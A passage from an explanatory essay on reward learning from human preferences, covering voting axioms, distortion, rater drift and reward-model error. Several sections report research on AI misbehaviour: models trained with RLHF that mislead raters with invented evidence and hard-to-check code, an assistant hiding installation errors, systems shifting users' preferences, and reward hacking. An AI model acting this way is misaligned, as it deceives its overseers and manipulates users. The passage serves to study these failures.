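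Borda count meets the first condition, so the standard loss does too when each response's score can be set independently. But a real reward model scores all responses with the same weights. Ge and colleagues study the simplest such model, a weighted sum of fixed features, and prove that the standard loss, like every other convex loss of the usual kind, can then violate both conditions.

A simplified example shows how a fit can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose answers differ only in warmth and detail. For 60% of raters, a unit of warmth is worth +1 and a unit of detail −0.9, and for the other 40% these values are swapped. Every rater would therefore prefer an answer with one more unit of both. Suppose also that half the comparisons are between answers one unit apart in warmth, and the rest are between answers half a unit apart in detail. The labels favour the warmer answer 60:40 in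 the first group and the less detailed answer 60:40 in the second. The fit gives warmth a weight of 0.41 and detail a weight of −0.81, which is twice as large because half the difference produced the same split. An extra unit of both therefore lowers the fitted score by 0.41, although every rater would prefer it. The score would still fall even if 1% of the comparisons showed raters unanimously choosing such an answer.

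Ge and colleagues prove the result under harder conditions than these, where every rater ranks every response and every pair counts equally. They also design a rule that meets both axioms. It builds its ranking from majority contests but never overrules a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find rewards with these properties.

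How often this happens in practice is unclear. Developers usually train the whole network, not just a weighted sum on top of it, so the fit has more freedom. Halpern and colleagues cite an extension to richer reward models, but like the original theorem, it shows only that violations can occur. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a more favourable result, that RLHF respects majorities if only one rater labels each comparison, as is common.

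### How far average value can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much value raters can lose on average when training relies on their comparisons. In their model, each rater gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where u(x) is the value the rater gives x and s measures how sharply choices follow values. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the trained policy's average value.

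With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below about s/2 when s is large. For example, suppose s = 10 and 4.8% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The majority's preference is so weak that they choose almost at random, while the few who want A nearly always choose it. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50:50. Yet A has an average value of 0.048, five times that of any other response. The labels don't distinguish A from the rest, so any method will probably miss it when there are many responses to choose from.

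RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score, and for large s its distortion is somewhere between about s and s²/4. With a cap on KL divergence from the reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. This can happen with three responses, A, B and C, when C appears in most of the comparisons but the reference policy almost never produces it. The reward model is fitted mostly to the comparisons with C, and can rank A and B in the wrong order. The policy then chooses the worse of A and B, because the cap prevents it from moving much probability to C.

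*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, traces the exponential loss of value to a mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the reference policy generates. When the two distributions match and the training clips extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A developer who collects comparisons on the reference policy's own responses should therefore avoid the worst case, while one who reuses preference data from other models might not. Both papers give worst-case bounds, which don't measure how much value a typical model loses.

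### Learning from win rates without a score

If each answer gets a single score, the scores can't represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A population can produce a cycle even if each rater's own preferences are transitive. If a third of raters rank the answers A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The *Tradeoff* paper cites a proof that, in one mathematical model of preferences, such cycles become nearly certain as the number of raters grows.

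*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) drops the score. Its preference model takes two responses and predicts how often raters would choose the first. Training then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy in a two-player game that no opponent can exploit. In the cycle above, a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of the time to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Gölz and colleagues prove that this approach reaches the lowest possible distortion, about s/2, for any reference policy and any limit on divergence.

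The guarantee requires more computation because the policy needs an opponent. The paper's main algorithm trains against a mixture of the current and initial policies, and another version uses an average of past policies. A system that only selects among sampled responses also needs more computation. Best-of-N scores each of N responses once, but *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) requires on the order of N² comparisons. For 64 responses, there are 2,016 different pairs to compare instead of 64 responses to score.

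The method also does not give minorities more weight. If one response wins a majority against each of the others, the equilibrium without the penalty is to always write that response. In the first example, it would choose A, as RLHF does, and the 40% who care five times as much would never get the response they prefer.

Collecting more comparisons from each rater may help more than changing the loss. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences, but that two per rater can, under mild conditions. If the same people judge two very similar pairs, those who are indifferent will give matching answers about half the time, while those with firm views will nearly always do so.

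### Raters with no preference to report

Asking a rater the same question more than once can also reveal that they have no stable preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels. The paper draws on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

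Responses differ in how much they reveal about a rater's values. Non-attitudes, which reveal the least, are answers from people who have no opinion but reply to complete the task. Constructed preferences reveal more, but raters form them on the spot, based on whichever considerations happen to stand out. Genuine preferences reveal the most and stay stable over time and across different wordings. A fourth group, measurement artefacts, comes from faults in the process, such as raters misreading the task.

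The proposed diagnostics compare a rater's answers with each other by repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or asking about several items that involve the same value. They don't detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two datasets, PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful prompts were on the same scale. When the same person rated similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100, and that of a reworded version of the same request at 0.

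The team classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. Because these cases were all inconsistent to begin with, we can't infer from them how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. Also, a person who uses the scale differently from day to day might still choose the same response in a direct comparison.

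In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters raised the average rating and changed the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only label noise, removing these raters should not have moved the average much.

Part of this may have other explanations. Raters who put nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings may produce consistency rather than the reverse. Removing the same number of raters at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model.

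### Whom a filter removes

Filtering raters could remove real minority views. A filter that drops raters who disagree with the majority will do this by design, and so will using a vote of reward models to reverse those raters' labels. Checking raters against their own earlier answers is safer, because someone who disagrees with everyone else but answers consistently will pass.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, which is some evidence that the filter wouldn't exclude a particular social group. It would still exclude a point of view, because the inconsistent raters were more permissive. Some of them may find the prompts harder to judge, and a person who sees two sides of a question may answer differently on different days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A in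 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. They advise excluding or down-weighting only the non-attitudes, but telling these apart from constructed preferences takes judgement about the content, which can be wrong.

### One policy for people who disagree

Even with perfect labels, a single policy has to settle disagreements somehow. Suppose that in the first example each rater gets nothing from the answer they like less:

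| Policy | Raters who get their preferred answer | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 0.60 |
| A and B in proportion to support | 52% | 1.16 |
| Always B | 40% | 2.00 |
| Each rater's own choice | 100% | 2.60 |

With a small β, the standard loss approaches the first row, and preference collapse leads to the same place. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for the second row, where policies represent groups in proportion to their size. The third row requires information about strength of preference, which the labels don't contain. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses that each implement a different voting rule, so a developer can choose the rule deliberately. That seems better than getting Borda count by default, but the developer still has to decide which rule to use.

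The approach in the last row avoids the conflict by no longer requiring one answer for everyone. Halpern and colleagues review several ways to do this, including training separate reward models for different groups, offering several answers for the user to choose from, and adapting rewards to each user from a few comparisons. Adapting to each user works well for a choice of drink. For a question of fact, it may reinforce what the user already believes, and Halpern and colleagues mention calls to limit it. Some decisions, such as whether to help with a dangerous request, can't vary by user because other people bear the consequences.

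Voting theory also assumes that the options stay the same while people vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), citing Dai and Fleisig, points out that a language model's possible responses are not a fixed list of candidates, and that the model changes as developers collect labels. Raters in a later round compare responses that earlier raters' choices helped to produce.

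## Preferences and data that change during training

The standard loss gives a label from the first week of a project the same weight as one from the last week. During the project, raters join and leave, the policy's responses change, and some of those responses may enter the next model's training data. Each of these changes can introduce errors that a developer would not find by checking a single batch of labels.

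### Raters whose standards shift

Rater drift is a change in raters' standards over time. Stiennon and colleagues thought it could occur because new raters joined during the project and existing ones gained practice. To check for it, they included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and tracked how often raters preferred each. Neither source changed, so a lasting change in these rates would suggest that the raters' standards had shifted. The rates stayed roughly constant, within noise.

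The check is easy to run but not very sensitive. With 400 such comparisons in a batch, chance alone typically moves the split by about 2.5 percentage points, which could hide a slow trend. It also detects only changes that affect the choice between those two sources. If raters became more tolerant of copied sentences and both sources copied equally often, the split would stay the same.

Undetected drift can make the reward model reflect raters' earlier standards. Suppose a project collects labels in 100 equal batches. In the first 80 batches, 30% of raters prefer A to B. The developer then rewrites the instructions, and in the last 20 batches 80% prefer A. The pooled labels favour B by 60:40, so a reward model trained on them with the standard loss scores B higher, even though most raters now prefer A.

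Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, change the DPO loss so that older labels count for less:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(h)

Here t is the time step at which a rater gave the label, T is the present, h is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The latest batch has a weight of 1, and each step back in time multiplies the weight by γ. At γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 13.5 steps. In the example, the true gap under the new standards is 1.39, and the loss gives:

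| γ | Weight on the last 20 batches | Weighted share for A | Fitted gap | Precision, in equally weighted batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 65% | 62% | 0.50 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 74% | 1.04 | 19 |

A stronger discount brings the gap closer to its current value but leaves fewer labels to average over, so random error grows. The paper's bound on lost reward reflects this tradeoff. For a simplified class of policies, the bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, compared with the square root in standard results without drift, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

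The team tested the loss on Llama-2-7B with artificial drift. In one dataset, the reward model PairRM supplied the labels up to a chosen moment and another, ArmoRM, supplied the rest. When the two disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, the discounted loss was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary methods at predicting current labels. In another dataset, survey answers shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. There, the discounted loss reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary losses. Adding the time step to the prompt hardly helped. Without drift, the discounted loss did as well as ordinary DPO.

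The method can follow a large change in the labels, but the experiments did not test it on drift in real raters. In one experiment, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known time of the switch. A developer would have to guess that time. The method also always gives the most weight to the latest labels, whether raters' standards have improved or slipped, so if raters are getting tired, it gives the most weight to the labels they produced when they were most tired.

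### Strain as a possible source of bias

The work itself might cause raters' standards to slip. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress, such as long exposure to distressing material, could make raters favour answers that comfort and validate the user over answers that move quickly to advice. Raters at the same vendor often share working conditions, so their judgements could shift together, and agreement rates would not reveal the shift.

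The paper calculates the effect this would have. Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The share of all labels favouring that answer then rises by f · δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53:47, a score gap of 0.12. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3.

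Averaging would not remove this shift, even if raters were affected independently. Correlation between raters would separately reduce the information that each extra label adds. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their labels are about as precise as those of 48 independent raters.

All these values are illustrative. The paper has no data on raters, and the evidence it cites about psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Evidence about people who compare chatbot answers is much scarcer. The paper's five predictions are untested, and testing the most direct one, that the preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure, requires records that only companies and their vendors hold. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot with 200 prompts and three versions of one open model. It would test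 whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether strained raters caused that style.

A developer could look for the effect by giving raters the same comparisons about distressing prompts at the start and end of their shifts. This would miss a bias that stayed constant throughout the shift.

### Responses unlike the reward model's data

Even if raters stay the same, their labels can become less useful as the policy changes. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model learns from the initial model's outputs, which mostly have low rewards. Its scores can therefore become unreliable for high-reward responses, which training makes more common.

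The exact solution under the KL penalty shows how easily the policy can move away from the responses in the preference data. Suppose the reference policy includes an invented citation in one response out of 1,000, and the reward model overrates such responses by 1. At β = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the trained policy writes them 96% of the time. A dataset of 10,000 pairs from the reference policy would contain only about 20 such responses, so about 20 labels would be the only direct evidence about nearly everything the trained policy writes.

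The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Christiano and colleagues recommended this in 2017 after their policies failed with early labels alone. In the example, however, if both responses in each new pair came from the trained policy, both would contain an invented citation in about 92% of pairs. The reward model could not learn from those pairs that a response without an invented citation is better, but it could learn this from pairs that match new responses with older ones.

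Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models, each on all the comparisons collected so far, which numbered about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700. The first set contained only human-written summaries and samples from one supervised model. The last also included summaries from policies trained with reinforcement learning against the previous generation of reward model. In more than 8,600 pairs, both summaries came from the same policy of this kind, and in about 1,400, one came from such a policy and the other was written by a human.

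When raters compared two summaries from a trained policy, the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest such pairs, so the reward models had little room to improve. ROUGE, which isn't trained on new labels, agreed with raters about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries and 50% on the trained policy's, no better than chance. The new comparisons' contribution can't be measured separately, because the team also improved its training settings and cleaned its data between generations.

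Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected new human feedback and updated their reward models and policies about once a week. They report that this efficiently improved both the data and the models. Short rounds give the policy less time to exploit an error in the reward model before raters see the results.

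But frequent rounds are expensive, and some developers now use AI judges for new comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention Tülu 3, an open family of models described in a 2025 paper by its developers. GPT-4o rated newly generated comparisons for Tülu 3's DPO training. An AI judge removes the wait for human labels, but it can pass its preferences on to the new model, including any it learned from its own raters.

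Repeated rounds also make rater drift harder to recognise, because raters label new responses each time. If they choose the longer summary more often than they did six months earlier, either their taste or the summaries may have changed. Having raters label the same fixed comparisons at both times helps to show which. Discounting old labels can also weaken the reward model, since old comparisons may be the only ones that train it to reject bad responses the policy no longer writes.

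### Errors that raters stop noticing

New comparisons can correct a reward model only if raters notice the policy's mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes mistakes harder to notice, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test in the benchmark.

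The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human ratings at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two people's ratings.

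Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged responses from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, could run their own tests on the programs, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong responses approved |
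|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the remaining errors can't explain the increase. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

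After training, the question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for, but still failed on harder inputs. Raters were often confident when they approved a wrong response. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own model.

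These were small models, and raters with more time might have caught more mistakes. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The programming result is also weaker evidence about learned rewards than the other two, because its reward imitated how people check programs and was not learned from their labels. Still, the models never received feedback from the people they misled. Training against a substitute for human judgement produced errors that also got past people. If the same raters had labelled outputs for another round of training, many of their labels would have rewarded those errors.

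### Raters who see only part of the work

An AI assistant may run commands or read web pages that the user never sees. The user then rates only the result, and more time to rate it would not reveal what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, a rater sees part of the assistant's behaviour, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the value they expect given that belief. The rater's choices otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then finds the policy whose work looks best to the rater, which may not be the one that does the best work.

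Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and the rater thinks 80% of installations without a visible error have worked. The rater values a log without visible errors at 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A long log that proves the installation worked takes time to read, which lowers its value by 0.1.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
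|---|---|---|
| Succeeds, with a short log | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds, with a long log that proves it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fails and shows the error | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fails and hides the error | −1.0 | 0.6 |

Hiding the error raises the learned reward by 1.6, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of hiding it over showing it by about 8.9 million. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the policy makes raters overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would. When the installation succeeds, the policy learns to write the long log, although the short one is better. They call this overjustification, meaning the policy gives up some real value so that raters underestimate its work less. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, any suboptimal policy that RLHF produces has at least one of these two faults.

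Raters may become more suspicious, but that solves only part of the problem. A rater who learned that half of the clean logs hid a failure would value a clean log at 0, which is still higher than the score for a log that shows an error.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe about the part they can't see could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. In some cases the comparisons would then determine the true values up to a constant, but in others even unlimited data would leave several possibilities open. The team's small experiments suggest that modelling what raters can't see can improve the policy. In practice, developers would have to estimate raters' beliefs, which may be hard.

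### Preferences that a system can change

The raters in this theory have fixed values and lack only information. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI system does. Its formal model uses a set of reward functions instead of one, so a person might rate the same action differently before and after the system influences them.

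Suppose a user values a thoughtful answer at 1 and a merely agreeable one at 0.8, but after ten agreeable answers values them at 2 each. Over 20 conversations, thoughtful answers would earn 20, while agreeable ones would earn 10 × 0.8 + 10 × 2, or 28. A system trained to maximise the total would learn to change the user's taste, even though the 20 agreeable answers are worth only 16 by the user's original values.

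Always using the original values would prevent this but also ignore any change of mind the user had good reason for. Relying on the most recent preferences, as time-discounted training does, would treat preferences the system has influenced as evidence of what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. It also shows that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence. These results concern incentives in a mathematical model and don't measure how much real assistants change their users.

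### Goblins in the training data

When training rewards a habit, later models can also pick it up from the text they learn from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1, a new model in ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

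The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This was partly because the instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language.

OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

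OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without those instructions. The same network produces both kinds of response, so behavior learned in one setting can appear in another.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
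2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a particular verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the responses the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those responses for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

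A loop like this can get around the KL penalty, which limits how far each model moves from its own reference policy but not how far the reference policy moves from one model to the next. Suppose each reference policy is an exact copy of the previous trained policy, and the reward stays the same. Each round multiplies the reference probability of a response by exp(r/β), before rescaling, so k rounds multiply the first reference policy's probability by exp(k · r/β), as would a single round with the penalty weight reduced to β/k. If each round triples the odds that a response mentions a goblin, and the first reference policy mentions one in 0.1% of responses, the rate reaches 7.5% after four rounds. Growth would usually be slower in practice, because developers also fine-tune on text from other sources.

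OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding agent.

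The evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature words is good, because the audit compared outputs on the same tasks, but the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. The evidence for the loop is weaker. The rise in creature words in responses without the Nerdy instructions could have happened within one network, without reuse of its outputs. The increase in GPT-5.5 fits the loop, but the old reward may also have been active during part of that model's training.

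OpenAI could have separated these explanations by training one model without the reward and another without the reused responses, but it reports no such test. It also reports no results from a later model trained after the full repair. It does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from raters, an AI grader or a fixed rule, so the goblin references may not have started with human preferences.

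## Which reward errors harm the policy

OpenAI's Nerdy reward overrated a few creature words, and overuse of those words spread well beyond the Nerdy personality. Many other reward model errors never affect a policy's behavior. Since 2023, several groups have studied theoretically which errors harm the policy, and they have found that the size of an error poorly predicts the harm.

### Selecting for favourable errors

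Any learned reward splits into two parts:

learned reward = true reward + error

A reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, so choosing high-scoring responses selects for both. Gao and colleagues worked out the case in which the two are independent and normally distributed. If each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2 and an expected error of 2.

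The exact solution under the KL penalty weights each response by exp(learned reward/β), which equals exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). If the error is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't change how the true reward is distributed, so the policy reaches the same average true reward, 1/β in this example, as it would with a perfect reward model. But half of its KL divergence comes from raising the error. For a fixed divergence K, the true reward therefore rises by √K instead of √(2K), or 29% less.

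### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this result depends on how rare extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay as x grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so an error ten standard deviations above the mean practically never happens.

For a heavy-tailed example, suppose every error is at least 1 and the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The error's variance is 0.75, less than in the normal example, and the true reward is still normal with variance 1. A response can score 100 with a true reward of 0 and an error of 100, or with a true reward of 5 and an error of 95. The smaller error is only about 1.2 times as likely as the larger one, but a true reward of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than a true reward of 0, so nearly all responses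 that score 100 are of ordinary quality. The expected true reward is about 0.4 for a score of 10 and 0.04 for a score of 100, so here independent error alone makes quality fall as scores rise.

A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. The proof by Kwa and colleagues takes the responses with values above some threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is any constant. As t grows, the average stays at least c higher, but the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. With c = 10 and the errors above:

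| Threshold t | Chance of a larger error, reference policy | Same chance, new policy | Rise in learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | About 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | About 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | About 15 | 0.0003 |

If the policy in the last row wrote those responses 1% of the time, its learned reward would rise by 15,000 at a divergence of 0.36. If the errors were instead normal with variance 1, raising the average error by 15 would take a divergence of at least 112.5.

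The true reward hardly changes in the last row. By the bound that Aouad and colleagues use, a divergence of 0.0003 can raise a normally distributed true reward by at most 0.024 standard deviations. This half of the argument assumes only that the true reward is light-tailed, not that the error is independent of quality. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* describes the independence assumption as the weakest part of an earlier version.

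The theorem guarantees that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. A response with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ would almost certainly never appear among a policy's samples. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With an ordinary penalty, they think the learned reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, and the true reward might grow too. They worry more about methods that hold the divergence near a target, as the 2019 project on fine-tuning from human preferences did. When the divergence is fixed, making rare exploits more extreme can raise the learned reward more than writing better responses does, so they expect the true reward to stay near its starting level. They support this with a toy model but don't prove it.

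When reward errors are light-tailed and independent, the true reward provably grows without limit as β shrinks toward zero, as long as the true reward has no upper bound.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat, which resemble what a real policy would write. The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

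Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so the team also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for attacking language models. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, and the average score would rise by only about 0.02. The exploits in the table require far less KL divergence for the reward they gain.

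The evidence is encouraging but limited. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the team measured scores rather than errors. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, although large true rewards could in principle cancel out large errors in the scores.

These measurements also don't explain overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward eventually falls, but light-tailed, independent errors would not make it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. They give an example in which the true reward is normal with variance 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses within 1 of average quality and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But nearly all of the highest scores belong to middling responses with large positive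 errors, and selecting ever higher scores can't raise the average true reward above 1.

Length bias could do more harm. Once answers are too long, making them longer increases the reward error and lowers quality, so selecting for the error also selects for worse answers.

A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, for example at 1 and −1, as researchers do with Atari scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can introduce a new error when extreme outcomes matter. A program that trades shares wouldn't learn to avoid huge losses more than moderate ones if both received the same reward. Capping also doesn't help with errors that depend on quality.

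### An accurate fit on the wrong comparisons

Errors can also come from the choice of pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, with raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They prove that the error in the fitted weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. They also construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects.

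The two results are compatible because the first measures error mainly on the kinds of pairs that raters compared often. For a simpler example, suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and raters compare A with B 10,000 times and A with C once. There is a 12% chance that the single A–C label favours C. If it does, the fit pushes C's score as high as it can. If the developer limits score gaps to 5, C scores 5 above A when it should score 2 below, an error of 7. The root mean square of this error over all 10,001 comparisons is only about 0.07, because only one of them involves C. The reward model therefore looks accurate on new pairs chosen in the same way, but the policy always writes C, the worst response.

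More comparisons of A with B would not help, because the policy has a 12% chance of losing 2 at any sample size, an expected loss of 0.24.

Zhu and colleagues fix this with pessimism. Their method finds all the reward functions that are reasonably compatible with the labels and chooses the policy whose lowest value under any of them is highest. Measured against B in the example, A's score is at least 0.96 higher with 95% confidence. With one label in its favour, C's score could still be 1.9 lower than B's, so the pessimistic policy writes A.

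The method's error bound is proportional to the usual square root of the ratio of features to comparisons, multiplied by a coverage factor. This factor is large if the comparisons contain little information about the best policy's responses. The comparisons don't have to cover bad responses well, because a pessimistic policy avoids responses whose rewards are uncertain. But it also avoids excellent responses that raters rarely compared. More generally, a pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any alternative that the data cover.

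This method doesn't apply exactly to large neural networks. For reward models that aren't linear in their parameters, the team's error bound includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data. They see the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism. Their analysis also suggests collecting labels for pairs unlike those already compared, which in the example would mean comparing A with C again.

Pessimism protects against missing information but not against rater bias, since more biased labels only make the method more confident.

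### The chi-squared penalty

If the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, a different measure of distance might work better. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a learned reward as a reasonable substitute for the true reward if the two are positively correlated under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the learned reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a sensible measure when people drive normally, because higher speeds go with shorter journey times. That correlation can break down once a policy optimises speed directly.

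They recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence. For single responses, this is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. The squared ratio heavily penalises making rare responses more likely. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of 100. In the table of heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 100 million.

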